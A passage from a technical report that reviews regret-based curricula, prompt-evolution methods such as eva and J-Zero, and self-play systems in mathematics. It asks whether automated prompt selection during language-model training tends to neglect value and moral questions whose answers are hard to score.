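| PLR, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 84% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
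| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 97% | 0.01 |
| By learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

The levels in the regret-based buffers were easier for the solver than random ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that both estimates are noisy because the solver sees only part of its surroundings and so predicts its rewards badly. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) also finds a bias against hard levels. Maximum Monte Carlo can be high only if at least one attempt went well, and positive value loss rises when the solver does better than it expected, both of which are unlikely on a hard level.

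Eva's best-minus-worst estimate shares this weakness, so a regret-driven curriculum could neglect hard value questions even with a perfect scorer.

Rutherford and colleagues' alternative, Sampling for Learnability, needs no value function. In the single-robot runs, they tested the solver on 5,000 random levels after every 50 training updates and trained it on the 100 with the highest learnability. They compared the method with the older ones on single-robot navigation, four-robot navigation, simple mazes, and grid worlds with varying rules. To test robustness, they sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found the small percentage on which each solver did worst, and tested it on those again. Solvers trained with Sampling for Learnability did best on their worst levels in all four settings. With four robots, the regret-based methods did no better than training on random levels.

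In the single-robot test, however, the methods performed about equally well on average across all 10,000 levels and differed only on the worst ones. An average over all prompts could likewise hide the neglect of a value domain that few of the prompts cover.

Much of the benefit seems to come from discarding levels that the solver always or never solves. When Rutherford and colleagues sampled the remaining levels with equal probability, the solver did worse than with learnability but better than with the regret estimates, both in single-robot navigation and in the grid worlds. A judge that errs at random would weaken this filter. The extra attempts would also take more compute in language training. In the simulator they added only about four minutes to a 42-minute run, because thousands of attempts can run in parallel without training updates. A language model would have to write every answer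 in full, and a judge model would often have to read it.

#### Why the exact-regret test excluded impossible levels

Rutherford and colleagues also tried selecting levels by exact regret, which they calculated as one minus the success rate. This formula is correct only for solvable levels, where the best policy always succeeds, so they selected only from those. The solver then did about as well as one trained on levels selected by learnability. Without the restriction, the same score worked poorly, because an impossible level has a success rate of zero and so gets the highest score, although its true regret is zero.

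The result supports the theory behind regret, but using regret requires knowing what the best policy could achieve. In a maze, checking whether a path to the goal exists is enough, but no comparable check can establish whether a better answer to a moral question exists.

Two 2026 papers approach the problem differently. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* trains a classifier to predict which settings are feasible and uses this prediction in place of the best policy's result. Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level that the solver has never solved. Their rule removes impossible levels, but also solvable ones that the solver hasn't solved yet. In a value domain, it would discard a hard dilemma if a strict judge had failed every answer so far.

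#### Better estimates in harder mazes

For levels that the solver has solved at least once, Mead and colleagues propose estimating regret with Maximised Negative Advantage, which compares the highest value the solver predicted during an attempt with what it then achieved. If the solver gets close to the goal and then wanders off, the estimated regret is large because the solver apparently could have done better.

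They tested it in mazes containing a key and a locked door. In most random mazes the solver can walk around the door, so levels that require the key are rare as well as hard. PLR did extremely poorly with either of the older estimates and much better with the new one. Selection by learnability also did poorly. Mead and colleagues suggest this is because learnability uses only the final outcome of an attempt, not how it unfolded. Learnability's success in Rutherford and colleagues' tests therefore doesn't carry over to every environment.

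Choosing among random levels works only if useful levels turn up often enough, and larger mazes required the key even less often. A trained creator that built each maze as the solver explored it gave the best results. Its advantage grew with maze size, but training took about four times as long. A better regret estimate would be limited in the same way if the pool of prompts contained few value questions.

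*TRACED* corrects positive value loss differently, by adding the error of a model that predicts how the environment will change after each action. The paper proves that this gives a tighter worst-case bound on the error in estimated regret if the weight on the added term matches a constant of the environment. This correction has no obvious use for a single question and answer, where no environment responds to the solver's actions.

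### When regret cannot fall

Even with exact regret, a creator can keep choosing levels from which the solver can learn nothing more. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the solver. The goal is at the end of the left arm in one maze and the right arm in the other. The solver gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for choosing the wrong arm.

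The solver can't know which maze it is in, so the best it can do is turn each way half the time, for an average reward of 0. The best policy for either maze alone would get 1. Regret is therefore 1 in both mazes, and training can't reduce it. Now suppose the creator can also choose ordinary mazes, where the reward is 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 for failing. Regret on an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, even if the solver fails every time. A regret-maximising creator will choose only the T-mazes, and the solver will never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

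This solver satisfies the minimax-regret rule because its largest regret is as small as possible. Under this rule, a solver that guesses in the T-mazes and fails everywhere else is as good as one that guesses in the T-mazes and solves every ordinary maze.

#### How ReMiDi works

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains in stages:

1. The creator and solver train in the usual way until they settle, here on the T-mazes.
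2. The solver's behaviour is fixed in every situation that those levels can produce.
3. The creator again maximises regret, but only over levels that the solver can distinguish from the earlier ones.
4. The process repeats with the levels that remain.

Beukman and colleagues prove that these stages preserve the original limit on the solver's regret. The largest regret on the levels not yet used also never increases from one stage to the next. The proof assumes that every stage reaches an equilibrium, which they approximated in the experiments by training for a fixed number of steps. In practice, they use one network and update it only on the parts of an attempt that differ from the earlier levels.

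The experiments compared ReMiDi with PLR, using exact regret to score the levels. When T-mazes were available, PLR trained almost entirely on them and did poorly on ordinary test mazes. ReMiDi moved on to other levels after its first stage and did better. The outcome was similar when the creator could blindfold the solver, although PLR's solver still solved many of the test mazes after training almost entirely without sight.

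PLR and ReMiDi differed most in a game with 64 levers, only one of which is correct. The creator decides whether the solver can see which one it is. The reward is 1 for the correct lever and -1 for any other, or 10 and -10 when the answer is hidden. Guessing at random therefore has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while regret can never exceed 2 when it is visible. PLR trained almost entirely on hidden answers, and its solver failed even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's solver chose correctly every time the answer was visible and did no worse than PLR's when it was hidden.

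ReMiDi also did better with four simulated robots that had to learn to walk while the creator could distract them with an unguessable task. For example, the four-legged robot earned an average reward of 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with PLR.

Beukman and colleagues designed all these tests to contain regret that training could not reduce. In a simpler game where every level looked different, ordinary regret-driven training reached zero regret on every level. They acknowledge that stagnation has not been a major problem in earlier benchmarks. One policy can often do well on all the levels, and inaccurate regret estimates may keep the creator from settling on levels where regret cannot be reduced. More accurate estimates could therefore make stagnation more common.

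### Chance and hidden facts

A curriculum can also mislead the solver about how often something happens. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) studied environments where the best action depends on a fact the solver can't observe. In one, the solver passes through up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. The apple is correct in 70% of levels and earns 3, while the banana is correct in the rest and earns 10. Always choosing the banana is best, with an average reward of 3.0 compared with 2.1 for always choosing the apple.

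A regret-driven creator can raise regret by changing which fruit is correct whenever the solver settles on one. In the experiment, how often each fruit was correct varied widely, and PLR did worse than training on random levels. Jiang and colleagues then kept the apple correct in 70% of levels and let regret influence only the layout of the rooms. The solver learned to choose the banana and to get through more complex layouts.

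Advice often depends on hidden facts too. Whether someone should report a colleague may depend on how the employer treats people who complain. If a creator kept writing cases where reporting ended badly, the solver could become too cautious in ordinary cases.

#### Invisible ice

In their other test, Jiang and colleagues used a driving task on tracks with invisible patches of ice. They compared four training methods: random levels, PLR, PLR with ice at its natural frequency, and their own method, SAMPLR. SAMPLR lets the creator choose icy tracks but corrects what the solver learns from them. At every step, a second simulator redraws the unseen ice according to its real probability, and the solver trains on the redrawn outcome. The table gives the average rewards on test tracks.

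| Chance of ice on each stretch | Random levels | PLR | PLR with natural ice | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (6% on average) | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

PLR gave the solver less ice than random selection did, even though icy tracks are harder. Jiang and colleagues say the likely reason is that drivers earn larger rewards on clear tracks, and regret grows with the size of the rewards.

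Icy tracks offered a narrower range of rewards, so the creator chose them less often, although the solver still had much to learn there. This is the closest parallel in these experiments to the neglect of a domain with compressed scores, but the narrow range here was real and not a scoring error.

Keeping ice at its natural frequency resembles a domain floor, because regret could not reduce its share. The fixed share clearly improved on ordinary PLR in natural conditions, but at 40% ice or more it did no better than random levels, so keeping a rare condition in training was not enough to make the solver good at it. SAMPLR did much better at 40% and 60%, but it needs the true probability of ice and a simulator that can return to any chosen state. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) notes that all methods of this kind assume developers can reset an environment to arbitrary settings.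 A prompt is easy to reset, but nobody knows the true frequency of every circumstance that a user might leave out.

### Keeping many environments alive

Instead of concentrating on the highest regret, a curriculum can train on many different environments at once. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) pairs each environment with a separate agent. The environments are obstacle courses for a two-legged walker. The first is flat ground, and random changes to existing courses produce new ones with gaps, stumps and rough terrain. POET adds a new course to the population only if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the current agents, and it gives priority to the most novel candidates. When the population is full, POET removes the oldest course.

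POET also regularly tries agents on one another's courses. A walker that learned on one kind of terrain may be a good starting point for another. These transfers were important to the results. POET solved courses that agents could not learn from scratch or through a sequence of courses that gradually approached the same difficulty. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, describes the resulting collection as a growing tree of challenges and solutions.

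POET selects the most novel environments from those of acceptable difficulty, whereas a regret ranking favours environments with the widest gaps in reward. A value domain with compressed scores might therefore survive more easily under POET's rule, provided that its scores fell within the accepted range. But POET reserves no places for particular kinds of environment, so a kind can disappear when its last example becomes the oldest in the population.

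Parker-Holder and colleagues also criticise POET because developers must set the acceptable range of rewards by hand and because training a whole population of agents takes a lot of computation. ACCEL reached courses of similar complexity with less than 0.05% of POET's simulator experience. It also produced a single agent to solve all of them, which is closer to the aim of training a general language model.

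*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, a method that searches for weaknesses in a trained football-playing system. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and reserves a place in its archive for each combination of cell and reference policy. Each place holds the situation in which the system had the highest estimated regret for that combination. MADRID was used to test a finished system, so the results don't show whether training on such an archive would have improved the system's play across the whole pitch.

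### How far the parallel with value questions goes

A contested moral question can behave much like the T-mazes. Suppose half the raters reward one stance, half reward the opposite, and the solver has no information about who will rate its answer. Any answer it gives will earn less reward from some raters than a different answer would have. A creator that measured regret separately for each rater would get a high value that training could not remove. Random noise in the scores can similarly keep a creator returning to a prompt, even when the solver's true regret is zero.

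ReMiDi's remedy is harder to apply to value questions. In the T-mazes, guessing is the best policy, so the creator can move on without loss once regret stops falling. With value questions, scores may stop improving because the scorer can't detect a better answer. A creator that set aside every prompt whose regret estimate had levelled off could avoid getting stuck on noisy dilemmas, but it could also abandon the value domain too early.

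All these experiments also had a clear definition of success. None used a scorer that was biased against correct solutions or one with an unclear goal. Researchers could easily imitate part of the problem by making the rewards noisy or compressed in one kind of maze and leaving them exact in the rest. They could then measure whether that kind received a smaller share of training and, using exact rewards in the final test, whether the solver became worse at it. Disagreement over what counts as a good answer would be harder to imitate, because nobody disputes where the goal of a maze is.

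## Prompt-evolution experiments on open-ended tasks

Eva and J-Zero both train language models on open-ended prompts and use reward models for scoring, so their results are more relevant to value questions than results from mazes are. Eva chose prompts by the gap between the best and worst scores and did somewhat better on its main benchmark than when it chose them at random. Its training prompts also shifted towards mathematics and coding. This shift fits the idea that training comes to neglect hard-to-score domains, but it has at least two other possible explanations, and the categories used to count eva's prompts don't separate value questions from the rest.

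### What the regret estimate added in eva

Ye and colleagues started from Gemma-2-9B-it, a 9-billion-parameter chat model from Google. In each round they used 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a varied collection written mostly by people, and scored the answers with ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model. They tested the model on Arena-Hard, where a GPT-4 model compared its answers with those of an older GPT-4. Its win rate rose from 41.3% to 51.6% after a first round of direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the original prompts, and to 60.1% after a second round on eva's rewritten prompts.

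Some of that gain would have come from any fresh prompts. For comparison, Ye and colleagues ran the second round on 10,000 new prompts from UltraFeedback, with DPO and with three related training algorithms.

| Training algorithm | Win rate after round one | Round two on new human prompts | Round two on eva's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.6% | 59.8% | 60.1% |
| SPPO | 55.7% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
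| SimPO | 52.3% | 54.6% | 60.7% |
| ORPO | 54.8% | 57.2% | 60.3% |

Eva did better each time without any new human prompts, although with DPO the difference was only 0.3 points. These figures combine the effects of rewriting prompts and of choosing which ones to rewrite. To separate them, Ye and colleagues kept the rewriting and changed the selection rule. The table gives the results with DPO, including win rates on AlpacaEval, which uses 805 general instructions and adjusts for answer length.

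| Prompts more likely to be rewritten | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| (No second round) | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| Small gap between best and worst score | 52.3% | 53.8% |
| High variance in scores | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| Low average score | 56.7% | 55.0% |
| All equally likely | 57.5% | 53.4% |
| High average score | 58.5% | 55.0% |
| Large gap between best and second-best score | 60.0% | 56.0% |
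| Large gap between best and average score | 60.0% | 56.0% |
| Large gap between best and worst score (default) | 60.1% | 55.4% |

Rewriting randomly chosen prompts accounts for 5.9 of the 8.5 points gained on Arena-Hard, and using the regret estimate to choose them accounts for the other 2.6. With 500 test prompts, each win rate has a sampling error of about two points. The comparison is more reliable than that suggests because both models answered the same prompts, but the 2.6-point difference comes from a single random seed and could still be partly due to chance. The choice of rewriting method mattered at least as much as the regret estimate, since four methods gave win rates from 57.2% to 60.6%.

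Longer answers may also explain part of the gain. The solver's answers grew about 13% longer in the second round, and judge models often give longer answers higher scores. On AlpacaEval, the plain win rate rose by 3.9 points, but the length-adjusted rate rose by only 0.3.

The result for small gaps is too large to be due to chance. A second round of training on those prompts barely changed the solver's performance, and Ye and colleagues conclude that such prompts can be unlearnable or irrelevant. However, the inverted rule selects prompts whose answers differ in quality but get similar scores, as well as prompts whose answers are about equally good. The same reward model also chose the prompts and labeled the better answer for training. The experiment therefore shows that the solver could learn little from these prompts with this reward model, but it might have learned more with a more discriminating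 one.

### Why variance did worse than the gap

Selecting prompts by variance did worse than selecting them at random, which is odd because the variance and the best-minus-worst gap measure the same spread in a normal distribution. Ye and colleagues explain that prompts with identical variance can have very different gaps, and report that the two measures were only weakly correlated.

That explanation can account for little when each prompt has only six answers. The standard deviation of six scores always lies between 0.29 and 0.5 times the gap between the highest and the lowest, so the gaps of two prompts with the same standard deviation can differ by a factor of 1.7 at most. The correlation could still be weak if nearly all prompts had similar gaps, but then drawing prompts in proportion to the gap would be close to drawing them uniformly at random, and the regret estimate could hardly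 have helped. Alternatively, the variance may have been computed from a different set of answers.

A simpler explanation is that variance is a squared quantity. If one prompt's scores are spread three times as widely as another's, weighting by the gap makes it three times as likely to be drawn, while weighting by variance makes it nine times as likely. Weighting by variance therefore concentrates the draws on fewer prompts. Concentration seems to have slightly hurt results elsewhere in the experiments too. When eva always took the prompts with the largest gaps instead of sampling in proportion to the gaps, its win rate was 59.5% instead of 60.1%, and its average rating on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, was 8.72 instead of 8.90.

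The choice between these rules matters a lot when a domain's scores fall in a narrow range. The earlier question about hiding a father's car keys had a tenth of the coding prompt's gap, so weighting by variance would make it roughly a hundredth as likely to be drawn.

### The shift towards mathematics and coding

Ye and colleagues sorted the prompts into eight categories (writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, mathematics, coding, STEM and humanities) and counted them before training and after each of three rounds. They report that eva's prompts shifted increasingly towards mathematics and coding. Each round used 10,000 prompts, so as those two categories grew, others must have shrunk. The chart's scale ends at 3,500 prompts, so no category made up much more than a third of the set.

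None of the eight categories is a value domain. An automatic classifier that had not been trained on labelled examples of the categories sorted the starting prompts, and it could have put the question about the father's keys under humanities, reasoning or roleplay. Humanities would have included questions about both Renaissance painting and euthanasia, so even if its share had fallen by half, the number of ethical prompts could have stayed the same.

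The scores of the starting prompts hint at which categories the regret estimate favoured. The category with the lowest average reward also had the largest gap between best and worst scores, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign of potential to improve. If this pattern holds, the estimate would favour a value domain where the scorer marked answers harshly over one where it gave most polite, fluent answers a high mark, because scores near the top of a scale have little room to differ.

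#### Curriculum, neglect or rewriting

Ye and colleagues interpret the shift as a useful curriculum, in which the creator finds what the current solver can still learn. They also offer a mathematical argument for favouring large gaps. Training balances reward against drift from the starting model, and for the policy that balances them best, the DPO loss on a pair of answers is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(r_{\text{best}} - r_{\text{worst}}\bigr)$$

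where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With no gap, the loss is 0.69. The coding prompt from the earlier example, with a gap of 0.60, would bring it down to 0.44, while the question about the keys, with a gap of 0.06, would bring it down only to 0.66. The coding prompt therefore offers almost nine times the reduction. Ye and colleagues suggest that training on such prompts first makes learning more efficient.

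But r in this formula is the reward model's score, so the argument assumes the scores are right. If a better scorer found a gap of 0.60 between the answers about the keys, that question would offer the same reduction as the coding prompt. The argument explains why a large measured gap is useful for training, but it applies equally well to a curriculum that neglects domains its scorer can't judge.

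The rewriter may also have caused some of the shift. One of its instructions is to replace general concepts with specific ones, leaving "less room for ambiguity". Such changes make a coding prompt harder, but it remains a coding prompt. In one of Ye and colleagues' examples, four rewrites turn a request for a transaction manager into a request for software that manages cloud services. A moral dilemma might lose the ambiguity that made it a dilemma, or turn into a planning exercise that a classifier would call reasoning. Most of the increase in Gemini's ratings of the prompts' complexity came in the first round, when they rose from 2.90 to 3.84 out of 5, and by the third round they had reached only 3.98.

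Eva's settings make it possible to separate selection from rewriting. Given the 80–20 mix of rewritten and original prompts, selection alone should multiply a category's share in the first round by

$$0.2 + 0.8g$$

where g is the category's average gap divided by the average gap of the whole set. If the gap for mathematics were 20% above average, its share should grow by 16%. Any larger change would have to come from the rewriter moving prompts between categories, or from the classifier labelling rewritten prompts differently. A more direct test would be to count the categories in the run that rewrote prompts chosen at random. The chart of categories covers only the original prompts and eva's default method, so it can't show how much of the shift the regret estimate caused.

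#### Whether the shift helped

On MT-Bench, the solver's ratings in coding, mathematics and reasoning gradually improved over the rounds. This is consistent with a useful curriculum, although MT-Bench has only 80 questions across eight categories, and a model grades the answers. The additional mathematics prompts made little difference to the solver's accuracy on mathematics tests with fixed answers. After a round of eva with DPO, accuracy fell from 24.6% to 24.3% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 18.5% to 18.0% on a harder variant. With SPPO, both rose by about half a point.

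Ye and colleagues ran no ethics benchmark. Their closest test was TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and the score changed by less than a point. A model could score perfectly on the test and still give careless moral advice.

In the experiment, then, the mix of prompts moved towards subjects with checkable answers while general benchmark results improved. None of its measurements could have detected whether answers to value questions got worse. Ye and colleagues also tried a larger reward model, with 27 billion parameters, which raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 55.4% to 56.1% and barely changed the result on Arena-Hard. Comparing the category shares under the two reward models would have helped explain why the humanities declined. If they had kept a larger share under the better reward model, poor scoring would be a likely reason for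 their decline under the weaker one.

In slides for the 2025 conference talk *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving for RL of LLMs*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues list as an open question what signals besides reward indicate that a prompt is useful. The question is pressing for value domains because the reward is the part most likely to be wrong.

### How cheaply eva could keep unselected prompts

The online version of eva provides some evidence on how much protecting part of the training set from selection reduces performance. The solver won 52.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard after training with the RLOO algorithm on 10,000 human prompts. With eva, it won 57.3% after 10,000 prompts, old and new combined, and 62.4% after 30,000. Ordinary training needed 60,000 human prompts to reach 62.7%.

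Online eva reserves half of each batch for unranked human prompts once its store of rewritten prompts is full, but Ye and colleagues also tried other proportions. In the runs of 10,000 prompts, the win rate was 57.0% when human prompts made up a quarter of each later batch, 57.3% at half, and 57.5% at three-quarters. Reserving most of each batch for unranked prompts did not measurably lower the win rate. That is encouraging for a domain floor, which would reserve much less of each batch, although a floor for value questions would also depend on how well the scorer could grade the answers.

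In the 30,000-prompt run, the human prompts run out a little after the halfway point, so roughly the last two-fifths of the training uses only prompts descended from earlier high-regret ones. That run had the best Arena-Hard result of the three lengths, so a developer guided by that benchmark alone would have good reason to choose it. The developer could easily restart the human collection from the beginning, or hold back its value questions for later, but that would mean repeating prompts the solver had already seen.

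### J-Zero and the two tests a prompt must pass

J-Zero starts with no prompts. Its creator, a language model, writes tasks from a single general instruction. Because J-Zero has no human prompt collection to draw on, a kind of question that the creator stops writing can return to training only if the creator writes it again.

Chu and colleagues give the creator the following reward for a well-formed task:

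$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \bar{r} - \lambda\,\frac{|C|}{N}\Bigr)$$

Here r̄ is the judge's average score for the solver's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last term penalizes repetition. C is the group of tasks whose wording overlaps with this task's, N is the number of tasks in the batch, and λ sets the penalty's strength. A malformed task gets a negative reward.

J-Zero then filters questions by the standard deviation of their scores, so a moral question must pass two tests. Its average score must be low for the creator to have a reason to write it, and its scores must vary widely for the filter to keep it.

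Both tests depend on how high the judge's scores are for that type of question, which J-Zero's training of the judge doesn't determine. The judge is a reward model whose raw output can be any number, and the logistic function converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The judge learns from pairs of answers to the same task, and its loss depends only on the difference between their raw outputs. Adding 4 to the raw output for every answer to one task would leave the loss unchanged but greatly change how the creator and the filter treat the task. The table shows this for three answers whose raw outputs are always one point apart.

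| Raw outputs | Scores after conversion | Creator's reward before the penalty | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5, −4, −3 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −1, 0, 1 | 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The judge distinguishes the answers equally well in all three rows. If it scores moral advice generously, as in the last row, the creator has almost no incentive to write moral questions, and the filter would reject them anyway. If it scores harshly, as in the first row, the creator has a strong incentive to write them, but the filter still discards them. Only a domain with scores near the middle does well on both tests.

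In practice the level is probably not arbitrary, because a reward model may well learn to give lower outputs on tasks where most answers are poor. The creator's reward relies on this, but the loss does not guarantee that the levels for moral advice and algebra are comparable. Eva avoids this problem when its scores are raw outputs, because subtracting the worst score from the best cancels anything added to both. J-Zero could do the same by measuring the spread before conversion, which would give all three tasks in the table the same standard deviation. The creator's reward would need a separate correction, perhaps by comparing each task's average score with the usual average in its domain.

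#### Compression matters less once a prompt is chosen

J-Zero trains the solver with GRPO, which rescales the scores for each task by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. After rescaling, the best answer is about 1.2 standard deviations above the average in the middle row of the table and about 1.0 in the last row. If the filter let the compressed task through, the solver would therefore learn almost as strongly from it as from the other task. DPO, which eva uses, also ignores the size of the gap between the two answers in a pair, since it uses only which one scored higher.

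In both systems, compressed scores cause most of their harm when the creator chooses prompts. A floor that admitted moral questions regardless of how widely their scores spread could restore much of the lost training signal, provided that the scorer usually ranked the answers correctly. Where it doesn't, rescaling makes matters worse, because six equally good answers whose scores differ only through noise would produce updates as large as six answers that differed in quality.

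#### J-Zero's results and its changing judge

Chu and colleagues tested J-Zero on two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the initial judge. They compared it with R-Zero, which relies on agreement among the solver's answers, and G-Zero, which relies on hints. J-Zero outperformed both by an average of 4.2 points on eleven benchmarks with checkable answers, seven of them in mathematics, and by 8.0 points on three benchmarks without checkable answers. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the others began to get worse after two.

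These results are evidence against the broadest worry, that regret-driven curricula neglect open-ended work in general. Any shift by the judge-guided creator towards subjects with clear answers did not harm performance on the open-ended benchmarks, where its advantage was larger. However, value questions are a small part of open-ended work. A model that learns to write clearer, more complete answers could gain eight points on general instructions even if its training included no moral dilemmas.

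Chu and colleagues attribute the lasting improvement mainly to training the judge alongside the other two models, since a frozen judge gave weaker results overall. Joint training could gradually repair compressed scores in domains that stay in the curriculum. But the judge's training pairs come from the creator's latest tasks, so the judge trains only on subjects the creator still writes about. If generous scores led the creator to drop moral questions early on, the judge would have no pairs of moral answers to learn finer distinctions from, and its scores for them would probably stay generous. A small permanent set of value questions in the judge's training data could break that cycle, even if the solver never trained on them.

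## Self-play experiments in mathematics

Training curricula can lose coverage even when answers are comparatively easy to score. Most mathematics questions have a single right answer, yet creators rewarded for writing questions of the right difficulty have ended up writing the same few types repeatedly. This curriculum collapse has also occurred when a program checked every answer exactly, so it doesn't require a bad scorer. In value domains, it would add to the existing scoring problems.

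### R-Zero's penalty on repeated wording

R-Zero, the method of Huang and colleagues, starts with a base model and no questions. One copy of the model, the creator, writes questions and another, the solver, answers them. The two train in turns. The creator's reward, the filter on questions and the solver's training answers all depend on agreement among the solver's answers.

To discourage repetition, R-Zero groups similarly worded questions using BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. As in J-Zero, the penalty on a question depends on its group's share of the batch.

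This penalty covers only wording, and only within one batch. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a stronger language model sort 200 questions from R-Zero's fifth round by mathematical task. Three types made up 59.5% of the sample, and R-Zero's own grouping method split the largest type into 22 groups. If a type fills 44% of a batch and splits evenly into 22 groups, the penalty on each question is 0.02 instead of 0.44. The agreement reward goes up to 0.5, so repetition barely lowers the creator's reward.

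In their R-Diverse experiments, Li and colleagues tracked repetition in R-Zero's questions during training. Repetition rose within and between rounds even as the repetition penalty fell, so a developer watching only the penalty would have concluded that the questions were becoming more varied. When GPT-4o compared new questions with their three nearest predecessors, the share it judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84%.

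Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that nearly all of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds, and that standard measures of word overlap missed it. Rewards are also an unreliable warning, because they can rise steadily while the generated tasks degenerate, as *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) found in related experiments on reasoning tasks.

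### Whether bad scoring caused the collapse

R-Zero's results alone can't settle this report's question, because R-Zero rewards agreement instead of correctness and its scores fall as its questions become less varied. *Questioning the Questions* found that the five most common question types grew from 17% to 69% of the training questions in five rounds. Over the same rounds, the share of new questions that were valid (free of contradictions, missing conditions and ambiguity) fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. The agreement filter made this worse, since only 27.6% of the questions it kept in the fifth round were valid. By the tenth round, the solver's most common answer was correct on only 2% of the valid questions, and the solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks had dropped from a peak of 49.1 to 34.6, below the base model's 46.2.

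The same paper's method, R-Quest, handles invalid questions and repetition separately. The solver learns to reject invalid questions, and a frozen copy of the base model compares each new question with eight others from the batch to check whether they set the same task. The best average in five rounds was 51.6 with both checks, 51.0 without the novelty check, and 50.3 without the validity check. In longer runs, removing the validity check led to a late collapse, while removing the novelty check caused only a mild decline. Invalid questions therefore seem to have harmed R-Zero more than repetition did.

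#### Collapse with exact checking

Theorem proving provides a cleaner test. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks every step of a proof. They wanted a solver to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible. For each target still unproved, the creator wrote a simpler, related theorem, and the solver attempted it eight times.

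In one version, the creator's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded. After about four million attempts, the creator began to produce many more provable theorems, but they had become strange. More than 80% had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion was nearly ten times as long. The compiler checked the proofs correctly and the theorems were suitably difficult, but the extra training material didn't help the solver prove more targets.

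Bailey and colleagues prevented this collapse with a guide, a frozen language model that scores each new theorem for clarity and relevance to the target. The creator's reward is the difficulty reward multiplied by the guide's score. With the guide, new theorems kept roughly the length and form of the targets. The projected final success rate was 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it, though these projections can shift by about a percentage point depending on the data used.

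In these experiments the creator ended up producing one form of theorem, but working from a different target each time limited how far its topics could narrow. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that theorems from STP, an earlier Lean system, concentrated on particular subjects despite varied starting examples. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) responds to the drift towards artificial complexity with a creator that directly increases a measure of diversity.

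The Lean results show that strong verification isn't enough to prevent diversity collapse, which the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) attributes to weak verification. A reward for difficulty doesn't favour variety, so once one kind of question reliably earns it, training makes the creator write more of that kind. A perfect scorer for moral advice would remove one cause of neglect, but some moral questions could still be neglected because the reward wouldn't favour variety.

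### R-Diverse: memory and comparison by skill

R-Diverse changes both what the penalty compares and how far back the comparison goes. It compares questions by the skill they need. A code-writing model translates each question into a short Python function with generic variable names, and a second model turns that function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar functions get similar embeddings. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and another about cars and wheels can share hardly any words but produce almost the same function.

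To catch repetition across rounds, R-Diverse keeps a memory bank of embeddings of earlier questions that passed the agreement filter. The creator loses reward if a new question is too similar to its nearest match in the bank, which discourages copies, or too similar to the bank as a whole, which discourages more questions of a kind the bank already has many of. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training set, so that it retains earlier skills.

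The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which scored 42.6 before training.

| | R-Zero | R-Diverse |
|---|---|---|
| After three rounds | 49.07 | 50.68 |
| After five rounds | 42.9 | 52.59 |

In Li and colleagues' main comparison, R-Diverse scored 52.59 after five rounds, and R-Zero scored 49.07 after three, when it was at its best. After three rounds, R-Diverse led by only 1.6 points. Its larger advantage was that it kept improving, while R-Zero later lost almost everything it had gained. R-Diverse's final average was 49.6 without the memory bank and 50.5 without the comparison by skill. GPT-4o still judged 53% of questions to be repeats, down from 59%.

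The improvement looks smaller in a later replication. *Questioning the Questions* ran both methods for five rounds and reported an average of 49.8 for R-Diverse's best round and 49.1 for R-Zero's.

The memory bank would work in any domain with a suitable way to compare questions, but Python functions are a poor way to compare moral questions. The question about hiding a father's car keys and one about revealing a friend's secret could both become a function that returns "intervene" if the expected harm is above a threshold. R-Diverse would then penalise the second as a copy of the first, although the first is about dementia and dignity and the second is about a promise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not work in domains that are hard to formalise.

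### Prism: a bonus for neglected topics

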